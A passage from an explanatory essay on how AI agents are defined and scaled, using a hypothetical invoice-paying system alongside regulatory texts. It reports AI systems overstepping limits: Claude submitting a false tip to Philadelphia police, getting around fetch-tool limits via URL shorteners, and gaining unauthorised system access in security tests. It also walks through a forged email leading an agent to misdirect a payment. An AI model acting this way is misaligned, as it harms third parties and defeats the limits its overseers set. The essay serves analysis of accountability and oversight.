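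| What the dimension measures | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How little a person has to step in | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy |
| How long or difficult a plan it can carry out | Long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
| How little the instructions have to spell out | Underspecification | Part of the general definition | Part of autonomy |
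| How many kinds of task or setting it can handle | None | Goal complexity and environmental complexity | Generality |
| How much it changes the world | None | None | Efficacy |
| Whether it acts towards a goal at all | Goal-directedness | Assumed | Required |

All three scales include acting without a person's help and carrying out long or difficult plans. Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the size of a system's effects. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy on their scale but only 1 for efficacy, because it can't affect anything except the game.

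Accounts that treat agency as a matter of degree can still exclude some systems altogether. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't count a system as an agent if it has no goal or can't influence an environment. Chan and colleagues deny agency to factory robots, which they call highly autonomous, because the robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product. This is surprising, because they declined to draw a line between agents and other systems, and a welding robot has at least one of their four characteristics: it acts on the world with no person in between.

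### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent tries to keep both a line and a scale. A system has to meet three requirements before it counts as an agent at all:

- environmental impact: it can change its environment in meaningful and lasting ways that someone can observe or measure;
- goal-directed behaviour: it pursues goals through planning in several steps, and adapts the goals to its environment instead of aiming at a fixed target;
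- state awareness: it maintains a representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

Bent then grades agents as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions. Environmental interaction is how well the system perceives and manipulates its surroundings, and goal-directed behaviour is how complex its goals and plans are. Temporal coherence is how consistently it operates over time, which requires memory. Learning and adaptation is how well it improves through experience. Autonomy is how well it operates without constant guidance, including when something goes wrong.

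Simple chatbots are not agents by this standard, because they typically have no meaningful effect on their environment, keep no lasting record of its state and only react. An ordinary robot vacuum is an agent. Bent puts it at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals, and at the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence, since it stores maps and remembers where its charging station is. Recommendation systems qualify if they keep track of each user, clearly pursue a goal and have a meaningful effect, but Bent thinks many don't. A language model with tools may qualify, depending on how its developers connected the tools and whether it keeps track of what has happened.

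Expert systems, which apply rules written by people to a narrow field such as diagnosis, are harder to classify. Bent excludes static ones partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and Bent says the vacuum robot can't improve through experience either. If being unable to learn rules out these systems, it should rule out the robot too.

The requirement of adaptive goals does not include learning, because Bent distinguishes coping with a problem now from doing better next time. A robot that steers around a chair copes with the obstacle but does not necessarily get better at avoiding the next one.

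Bent's other reason, that expert systems don't interact with an environment, applies to a program that only advises a doctor. It wouldn't apply if a hospital connected the same rules to a drug pump and had the program monitor a patient's blood pressure and plan the night's doses. That program would have at least as good a claim to being an agent as the vacuum robot. The simplest fix is to stop excluding expert systems for not learning. The scale would also need a level for systems that don't learn, because even its lowest level describes a system that does.

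The minimum requirements also leave the disagreement about factory robots unresolved. Bent's example of a system that just meets the requirement for interacting with its environment is a robotic arm that picks up parts from predefined locations. Chan and colleagues say that much the same sort of machine has no agency.

### Would two careful raters agree?

Bent calls these ratings purely illustrative and leaves measurement to later research. Nobody seems to have tested whether two people would rate the same system alike on the five dimensions, but there is some evidence from similar scales.

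Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three researchers rate ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. The researchers read the code without running it and gave each application a lower, middle or higher level of autonomy on five attributes. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

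The overall agreement score was 0.64, which the paper calls substantial, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By attribute, the scores were 0.67 for how the application coordinates its agents, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for how well people can observe the system, and 0.30 for the actions it can take.

The raters probably agreed more often than the kappa of 0.30 suggests. In the final ratings, eight applications were at the higher level for actions and two at the middle level. If the individual ratings had the same spread, two raters would agree by chance 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that they agreed about 78 percent of the time.

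Even so, the raters couldn't always tell from the code what an application could do, because developers could add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. The researchers also found it hard to say whether logs meant for developers made a system observable to its users. They left open whether an agent that asks for approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

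*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a similar test, in which two researchers independently rated how much 20 people had delegated to AI on a five-level scale. They chose the same level in half the cases and were never more than one level apart. The researchers could settle these differences by discussion. But if a company required extra checks from level 3 upwards, a one-level difference could decide whether a system got them.

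Other scales have had less testing. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven dimensions, but a single rater made all six assessments. Its developers created it alongside the systems they first meant to score and acknowledge that high scores may partly reflect this.

Objective measurements could replace some of these judgements. *Defining AI Agents*, which Bent wrote with Mia Lassiter, collects metrics for each of the five dimensions. One scores a successful journey by dividing the length of the shortest route by the distance travelled, so a robot that travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. This would be useful for comparing vacuum robots, but it doesn't apply to build C, which doesn't move. Lassiter and Bent also point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale depends on whether a system has "mastered" a task but doesn't define mastery.

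### Scoring the invoice system

Builds A and B are not agents by Bent's requirements. They change the world by making payments, but they follow fixed steps instead of planning. Build C plans and keeps track of what has happened from one tool call to the next, but Bent requires state awareness to persist "between interactions". If an interaction is a whole monthly run, the version of build C that writes notes to itself qualifies, but the version whose harness deletes the history after each run doesn't.

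Kasirzadeh and Gabriel number their levels. The table shows the scores a careful rater could defend, assuming the clerk approves build C's larger payments.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 4 to 9 |
| Build B | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 4 to 9 |
| Build C | 3 or 4 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 10 to 14 |

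The most surprising entry is Build A's autonomy, which fits both level 1 and level 4. At level 1, a system performs a single automated task and a person directly oversees everything else. At level 4, it performs all its tasks by itself in certain circumstances, and a person takes over in others. Build A pays standard invoices without help and leaves the rest to the clerk, so its level depends on whether the rater counts handling odd letters as one of Build A's tasks.

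Efficacy is uncertain for all three builds because none of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's environments quite fits a bank payment. The payment isn't mediated in their sense, since no person has to carry it out, but it doesn't involve touching a physical object either. This gap is awkward because one of their own examples contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions.

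Two raters could therefore disagree about most of the numbers but would still rank build C above the other two. The scale works better for ranking these systems than for measuring how far apart they are.

### What a total hides

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile of scores rather than a total, and one of their examples shows why a total would be a poor guide to safety. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, which the table below compares with an imaginary controller that opens a dam's floodgates when the water rises, with an engineer on call for anything unusual.

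| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Floodgate controller | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The totals are equal, but the systems differ on every dimension. The chatbot's answers have no effect until a person acts on them, and that person may notice a mistake. The controller can flood a village before anyone has checked what it is doing. But the controller can go wrong in only a few ways, and engineers can test most of them, while nobody can test the chatbot on every subject people will ask it about. The dam needs a spare sensor and a manual override, which would do little to make the chatbot safer.

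Adding the scores also treats autonomy and efficacy as interchangeable, so a point less of one offsets a point more of the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the danger of one depends on the other. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

### The AI Agent Index and its cut-off

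Anyone who compiles a list of agents has to decide which systems to leave out. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first edition of a public catalogue of such systems, traced the new risks of agents to Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. For the latest edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, declined to choose among existing definitions or offer another. They combined elements of several into four criteria, all of which a system has to meet:

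- autonomy: the user and the system at least share the planning and the work, which is the second of the five levels based on the user's role;
- goal complexity: it accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself;
- environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools;
- generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

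A listed system also has to be important, which means that it attracts enough public interest (10,000 searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 GitHub stars), its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several groups of leading AI companies. Finally, it has to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills.

Staufer and colleagues included 30 of 95 candidates in the Index, as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or other computer interface, and 13 were business platforms. The 65 they left out may still be agents. The Index omits tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, because they are too specialised. It would also omit build C, because only one company can use it. Yet build C passes most of the agency criteria, and it made four tool calls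 to deal with the printing firm's letter.

The requirement of three tool calls is arbitrary, but a rater can at least check it. If build C's operator limited it to two calls per run, the system would fail the requirement, and raising the limit would make it pass with no change to the model. Including the business platforms is more doubtful. Staufer and colleagues describe them as typically workflow builders with agentic actions inside individual steps, so Anthropic might call many of the systems built on them workflows.

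Their annotators disagreed on 37 of 1,350 entries, or under 3 percent. This doesn't show that people agree about how agentic a system is, because the second annotator reviewed existing entries, and many of those entries were plain facts, such as a release date. Autonomy also varied within a single product. Ordinary chat was at level 1, while the "deep research" mode of the same product could be at levels 3 to 5.

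The cut-off suits a catalogue of important products, but other purposes, such as legislation, need different ones. A finance manager deciding which systems need a spending limit would look for access to the company's bank account. Her list would include Build A, even though it isn't an agent by most definitions.

### The case for loose usage

Bent cites Ng among the researchers who prefer to keep the term broad because they worry that a strict boundary could stifle creativity and exclude useful research. Bent also considers the objections that five dimensions are too few for complex systems, and that nobody can impose new terminology on a large, decentralised field that has managed without an agreed definition for fifty years. Shavit and colleagues give the broad approach some support, since they expect many or all of their safety practices to apply whichever definition of an agent is used.

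Bent replies that the term's flexibility was once helpful but now gets in the way. Two papers at the same conference had "agents" in their titles. One described language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other described systems that learned games such as hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning. A benchmark for one kind may reveal little about the other. Bent adds that the framework can take on new dimensions, and that researchers are free to adopt it if they find it useful.

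The examples show that the word is ambiguous, but not how much harm the ambiguity does. Bent refers to "documented costs" but doesn't count, for example, studies that other researchers couldn't reproduce because they had misunderstood the term. The papers also described their systems, so a careful reader could easily tell the systems apart. The risk is greater for people who see only the word, such as a buyer reading a brochure.

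Bent's most practical recommendation is that researchers should state which dimensions of agenticness they are studying and how much of each their system has, and that benchmark developers should state which dimensions they measure. This doesn't depend on the minimum requirements, so authors who did it could still use "agent" as loosely as Ng would like.

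## Constraints, traceability and who answers for what an agent does

A finance manager who has listed every system with access to the company's bank account must still decide what each one may do there and who will answer for its mistakes. Some official definitions partly settle these questions by counting a system as an agent only if it works within limits people have set. Most define the agent first and then apply rules to it. If an agent breaks its limits, a definition that includes those limits may no longer cover it.

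### Three kinds of constraint

Build C works under constraints of three kinds:

- its task: "pay this month's valid invoices and sort out the problems";
- limits on its means: it has only five tools, and the harness could also refuse payments to any account the company has never paid before;
- approval rules: the clerk has to approve any payment over £1,000.

Only the task seems necessary for build C to be an agent. Without an instruction, the model would have five tools but no task to use them for, so it would fail Willison's definition and most purpose-based ones. If an engineer lifted the limits on its means, it could pay anyone, but it would still be an agent under every definition it met before. Without the approval rule, it would also still be an agent, but nobody would check it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* treats approval before each action as a design choice, and says it matters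 whether the developer, the deploying company or the user makes that choice.

In the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of the law of agency, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. An estate agent who refused all instructions from the homeowner would not be the homeowner's agent. If delegation is what makes something an agent, then some power to constrain it may belong in the definition. That power is a right to give instructions and doesn't require any particular limit, so a homeowner who says "sell it for whatever you can get" still has an agent. The restatement also doesn't recognise software as an agent in this sense, and one of its comments classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

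### Fewer permissions, or less of an agent?

Suppose an engineer caps build C's payments at £100, then removes the payment tool, and then removes everything except the mailbox search and the order lookup. For a run of four requests, going from five tools to two cuts the number of possible tool sequences from 5⁴ = 625 to 2⁴ = 16. The model still chooses which tool to use, reads each result and decides when to stop. It seems right to call this the same agent with fewer permissions, just as a bookkeeper is still a bookkeeper after her employer lowers her spending limit.

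If the engineer then also fixes the order of the requests, the system becomes a workflow. Constraints can therefore stop a system from being an agent by removing its choices, but not by making those choices safer.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, however, build C's efficacy score could fall as soon as it lost the payment tool. The lower score would fairly describe how much damage the system could do, but the model would still be choosing its steps in the same way.

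### Code that goes beyond the constraints

Constraints are central to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AI agent as software that can create plans to suit its context in an environment that isn't fully predictable. A *fully autonomous* agent can also write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's five-level scale is adapted from earlier work at Hugging Face. The invoice examples in the table are new.

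| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | Build B |
| Router | Which branch runs | What each branch does | The email router |
| Tool call | How to run a function | What the functions do | A model that fills in one order lookup |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | Build C |
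| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | Build C with a tool that runs any program it writes |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk as they cede more control. At the first four levels, developers control which code the system can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. A system that writes and runs new code could create security holes that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, and they recommend systems over which people keep some control. They recommend this even for general intelligence, despite the argument that a fully autonomous one might help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

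Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy requires an agent to write and run new code and to do so without predefined constraints. An agent can meet one condition without the other, and the constraints seem to matter more than the code. Coding agents write and run programs, often in a sandbox. The scale's one-line description, "creates & executes new code", would put a sandboxed agent at the top level, but the fuller definition would not, because the sandbox is a predefined constraint. Build C could empty the company's account without writing any code if its payment tool had no limits. Mitchell and colleagues mention this danger in a passage about agents with access to bank accounts.

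The paper's example of a 1980 false alarm supports the same conclusion. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for having a person check before anyone acts on a warning. But those computers weren't writing their own code, so the danger came from how people might have acted on their output, not from a high level of autonomy.

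On this scale, a system with no constraints is the most complete agent. A definition that requires constraints would exclude the systems that Mitchell and colleagues most want people to stop building.

### Two senses of traceability

People use "traceability" to mean either that a record links an action to the instruction, component and person it came from, or that someone understood the system well enough to answer for what it did.

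The second sense comes from work on meaningful human control, which began with debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to be able to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

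A wrong payment by build C shows the difference. Suppose a forger, posing as the company's cleaning firm, sends an email saying that the firm has changed banks. The next day, the real firm sends a valid invoice for £860, and build C pays it into the forger's account. Three weeks later the cleaners ask where their money is. An investigator can work backwards:

1. The bank's records show £860 going to an account the company had never paid before, on a request from the harness.
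2. The harness's log shows which run and which version of the model made the request. No approval appears, because the payment was under £1,000.
3. The history shows that the model read the forged email two turns earlier, copied the account number from it and didn't ask the clerk.
4. The settings show that an engineer built the payment tool to accept any account number, that the finance manager chose the £1,000 limit, and that the operator's instruction didn't mention changes of bank details.

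This is an excellent record, but it doesn't show why the model treated the email as genuine. The model may have written "supplier has updated its details" before making the request. That sentence is useful evidence, but it is also model output and may not describe the calculation that produced the payment.

The investigator may have more trouble finding a person who meets the tracing condition. The finance manager understood the spending limit but had never heard that the tool accepted new accounts. The engineer knew about the tool and assumed the clerk would see any change of bank details, but the clerk saw nothing. The company that trained the model knew that forged messages sometimes fool its models, but nothing about this invoice system. The engineer comes closest, since she could have found out what the clerk checked, though nobody had told her she would have to answer for wrong payments.

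The law firm Ashurst discusses this as the problem of "many hands". Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a division of work in which the model's provider handles monitoring and emergency controls, the system's provider adapts those tools to the setting, and the company that deploys the system oversees it in operation. This would help in the cleaners' case only if someone also checked how the three parties' work fits together. The company could give one person that job before launch, along with the authority to change the tool. It could also have the clerk approve every new account number, whatever the amount.

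A wrong payment by build A would be easier to trace, because the record would probably lead to a line of code and the programmer who wrote it. Trent (2026) explains the difference in *Don't Blame the Bot* by noting that people used to give software both a goal and a method, but often give an agent only the goal. Trent, a technology writer, still holds that when a deployed system acts, "a human created the conditions that made that action possible." That is true of the £860 payment, but four people created those conditions, and the statement doesn't show which of them should answer for it. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that designers keep strong responsibility, which would point to the engineer, but the finance manager's limit also let the payment through.

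### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police marked the tip as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

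Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which came out two days after that notification, has a category for incidents in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged that the incidents in its report had minimal real-world effects. That may well be true of a tip that ended up as spam, but the police had reason to object, because their unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

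The model had a very vague task and could submit forms, and evidently no approval rule stopped it. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if its evaluations had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that look for harmful actions. In the meantime, it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

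It is hard to say whom Haiku 4.5 was acting for. Anthropic's staff set up the evaluation, but presumably none of them wanted the police to receive a tip. On a strict delegation view, then, the model might not have been anyone's agent when it pressed "submit". Anthropic would be no less answerable, because it had connected the model to the internet and given it the task.

Anthropic established the date, the model and the task, so it must have had some record of the event. The delay was in finding that record and acting on it. Large developers keep many such records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns different and more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff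 found only in August among transcripts the search had not covered. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other cases as serious. Tracing an agent's actions on this scale now depends on a model to do much of the reading.

Neither sense of traceability works well as part of the definition of an agent. If the definition required a record, an operator could turn build C into a non-agent by deleting its logs. If it required someone who could answer for the system, rules written for agents would not cover a system that nobody understood, though such rules matter more for that system than for most. Traceability makes better sense as a duty of the people who decide to run an agent.

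### What triggers the official definitions

American law on electronic transactions has the broadest definition. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. A federal law of 2000 uses nearly the same words. Build A qualifies as easily as build C because the definition requires only that the program act without a person's review.

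The definition has the limited purpose of ensuring that two programs can form a contract for their users even if no person knew what either program was doing. The official commentary on the model law calls an electronic agent a tool and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. The commentary also anticipates that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

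The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "AI systems" and does not define agents separately. A system qualifies mainly through inference, meaning that it works out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition closely follows one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised in 2023. Build A probably falls outside the Act, whose introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Builds B and C fall inside it, so Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents does not affect whether the Act applies to them.

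Many duties under the Act depend on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is a purpose in the designer's sense, so the system doesn't need a goal of its own. If the finance manager used build C to rank job applicants, she would be putting it to a use that the Act treats as high-risk, and her company could take on the provider's duties. The definition works less well when a system changes its use without being told to. If build C started assessing the personal credit of sole traders before placing orders with them, that would be close to another high-risk use, even though nobody had changed the documentation.

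The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but this traceability requirement is not part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is closer to the classical definitions. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended area of use without outside control. By those definitions, build C is an agent but not an autonomous one, because the operator gave it its goal. Many vendors would call it autonomous, so a contract that uses the word needs to define it.

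Planning is more prominent in texts from 2026. In January the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on the security of AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and act autonomously in ways that affect the real world. In the same month Singapore published a governance framework that describes agents as planning and acting over several steps to reach a user's goal. After defining agents, the framework advises organisations to restrict each agent's tools and permissions and to keep people accountable.

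Australian government guidance includes limits in its definition of an AI agent. It describes an agent as software that perceives inputs, tracks its state and chooses actions to achieve set goals, all within the permissions and constraints people assign to it.

| Text | What brings a system within it | Build A | Build B | Build C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electronic-transactions law | It acts or responds without a person's review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
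| EU AI Act and OECD | It infers how to generate outputs | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | It senses, responds and acts to achieve its goals | Arguably | Arguably | Yes |
| NIST's request for comments | It plans and acts autonomously, with real effects | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | It plans and acts over several steps | No | No | Yes |
| Australian guidance | It chooses actions within assigned permissions | Arguably | Arguably | Yes, while it keeps to them |

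Taken literally, the Australian wording would exclude some of the behaviour that most needs rules. Another category in Anthropic's October report covers cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Claude was then acting outside its constraints, but it would be strange to conclude that it had stopped being an agent. The guidance is more fairly read as describing the agents that government departments ought to build. It makes sense to mention permissions to someone designing a system, but an investigator deciding whether a misbehaving system was an agent needs a definition without them.

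### British regulators and the deployer's responsibility

The UK's approach depends less on the label. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is made up of four regulators, which cover competition, finance, data protection and communications. Its paper *The future of agentic AI* does offer a definition, in which AI changes from a tool into an agent that acts on behalf of users, but it also sets out five levels of autonomy. The law firm Ashurst lists these as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, and notes that the last two are largely theoretical. (The "operator" here is the AI, whereas in Feng and colleagues' levels it is the user.) According to another law firm, Wiggin, businesses have asked regulators to base duties on what a system does, how autonomous it is and how much risk it creates, rather than on a simple split between agentic and non-agentic tools.

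On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. They hold that an agent's autonomy does not diminish the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, a position the DRCF's foresight paper had already taken. In Digital Watch's summary, no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that sell such agents.

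The Competition and Markets Authority had explained the same principle to businesses in March. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* states that a business is responsible for what an AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost the business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

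Comparing build C to an employee leaves out a difference in who bears the consequences. An employee who cheats a customer may lose her job or face a court, so she shares the consequences with her employer. Nobody can dismiss or fine build C in any way that matters to it. The people and companies around it bear all the consequences, which is a reason to decide in advance how they will divide them.

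The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It was concerned that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", as quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's main worry is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, and do so quickly and on a large scale. Firms that offer such products have to work out which of these activities need authorisation, and they can't avoid needing it by calling themselves technology providers.

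Responsibility for compliance stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. They have to show that they understand how autonomous the system is, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, including under stress. This requirement resembles the tracing condition, because managers can't meet it just by keeping logs. Albu reports that firms should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank would need to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It would then decide whether to accept the agent's payments. By 30 November the FCA had outlined good and poor practice, and *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

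Under this approach, the three builds of the invoice system raise much the same question. A company that only pays its own bills is unlikely to need FCA authorisation for any of them. A vendor that used build A to move its customers' money might well need authorisation, even though build A contains no AI.

These rules determine who answers to the regulator, but not who finally pays for the cleaners' missing £860. That may depend on the company's contracts with the vendor and the model's developer, and on how careful each of them was.

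### Agency as something people attribute

Some sociologists and anthropologists think accountability is what makes something an agent. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes machines, when they interact, rather than a property of an individual person or system. They also argue that this status is inseparable from holding someone to account. They draw on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who ask when people start to treat an AI system as an agent instead of asking whether it really is one. In a study by Anicker and a colleague, some people who had talked with a chatbot considered it an agent and others did not.

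Timaite and Castelle therefore think it makes no sense to describe AI systems as having "increasing agency". They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured." They partly approve of Mitchell and colleagues' levels, which depend on how much control people exercise over a system. But they object to the top level because it treats full autonomy as something a system could attain by itself.

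Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies can gain from the label. If people accept that an AI model is an agent, they may blame the model for harm instead of the company that made or sold it. Trent describes hearing something similar in meetings and incident reviews, where people say that the agent "went rogue" or that the bot did it. Trent's account is one commentator's impression, and Timaite and Castelle's warning concerns an incentive, so neither shows how often the label shifts blame. In Britain the label shouldn't change a firm's duties to its regulators, though it could still affect what customers and newspapers believe.

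The relational account fits the case of the wrong payment quite well. A clerk who complains that build C "should have asked me" treats it as something that owes her an explanation, while an auditor who ignores the model and questions the engineer does not. Both can be reasonable, and no measurement of the model would show that either was wrong about its agency.

However, the account leaves out a difference that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Build C chose to copy an account number from an email, which build A could not have done, whatever the company called either of them. People need some word for this difference so that they can work out what to test and where a payment might go wrong, although Timaite and Castelle could reply that it is a fact about software and doesn't require the word "agency". Chan and colleagues, whom they criticise, wrote about agency partly to challenge the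 belief that developers fully control what their systems do. A company that refuses the label might check each of build C's five tools separately and never ask what the model could do with all of them.

Refusing to call a system an agent can also shift blame. A vendor that says it sells only a tool implies that the customer misused it, and the FCA evidently expected some firms to rely on the name "technology provider". A report on the £860 can avoid both evasions by describing everything that happened: the model accepted a forged email, the engineer's tool allowed payments to new accounts, and the finance manager's limit meant that nobody checked the payment.

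## Whether the classical definition fits current systems

Some researchers think the classical definitions adequately cover systems like build C. Others want a new definition, and a few think many products now sold as agents don't meet the classical ones. Current systems easily meet some of the classical conditions but only partly meet others, so it helps to consider each condition separately.

### Autonomy

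Wooldridge and Jennings called a system autonomous if it operated without direct intervention and had some control over its own actions. Coding agents have some control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the person or by Claude. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 percent of those about how to do it.

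The other half of the condition, that an agent works "without direct intervention", is harder to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls from customers' systems, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude classified the calls and couldn't see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere. A strict reading of the condition would exclude much of this activity, which seems too narrow, since a bookkeeper whose employer signs the cheques still works independently.

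How much a system can do alone also depends on the task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

In *Mind The Gap*, a survey of official definitions, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that a system becomes autonomous through a change of structure, when engineers put a model in a loop with tools. This explains how build C differs from a chatbot. But build C has the same loop whether or not the clerk must approve its larger payments, so the company still needs a word for that difference.

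### Reactivity

Build C responds promptly to the results of its own actions, but it may miss other events. If a supplier withdraws an invoice after the model has read it, the notice reaches the model only if the model searches the mailbox again or the harness passes the message on. This limit comes from the software around the model, since an engineer could have the harness check for new email before every payment.

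A system can also respond in good time but respond badly. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a system that has to arrange a meeting with someone, finds that the person is busy, and books a meeting with somebody else. The system meets Wooldridge and Jennings's condition because it noticed the obstacle and adapted, but its user would have preferred to meet the original person on a different day.

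### Initiative

A system can take the initiative by starting work or by deciding what to do once it has started. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the software developer Holloran (2026) describes a computer that starts a Claude Code session five times a day. The sessions sort reported problems, repair failing automated checks and write features that Holloran requested the night before. Holloran then reviews the changes and decides whether to accept them. A timer starts each session, as it does in build A. The model takes the initiative afterwards, when it works out why a check failed and what would fix it.

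A vaguer instruction leaves more room for initiative. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an experiment in which a model received a computer, a working iPhone app, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Over 24 hours it made 1,129 tool calls. It improved the app's code and spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers, which nobody had told it to do. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and the balance fell to $250.50. The model failed as a business operator, but Wooldridge and Jennings asked for initiative in pursuit of a goal and didn't require the goal to be achieved.

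### Social ability

The classical authors expected agents to communicate in special languages. KQML, from the early 1990s, labelled each message with an operation such as "ask" or "tell". Its successor, FIPA-ACL, gave messages a formal structure with fields for the sender, receiver and content. Developers are now building replacements. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classified nine that are in active use. Most supported several predefined message formats, and two let agents negotiate a format while running.

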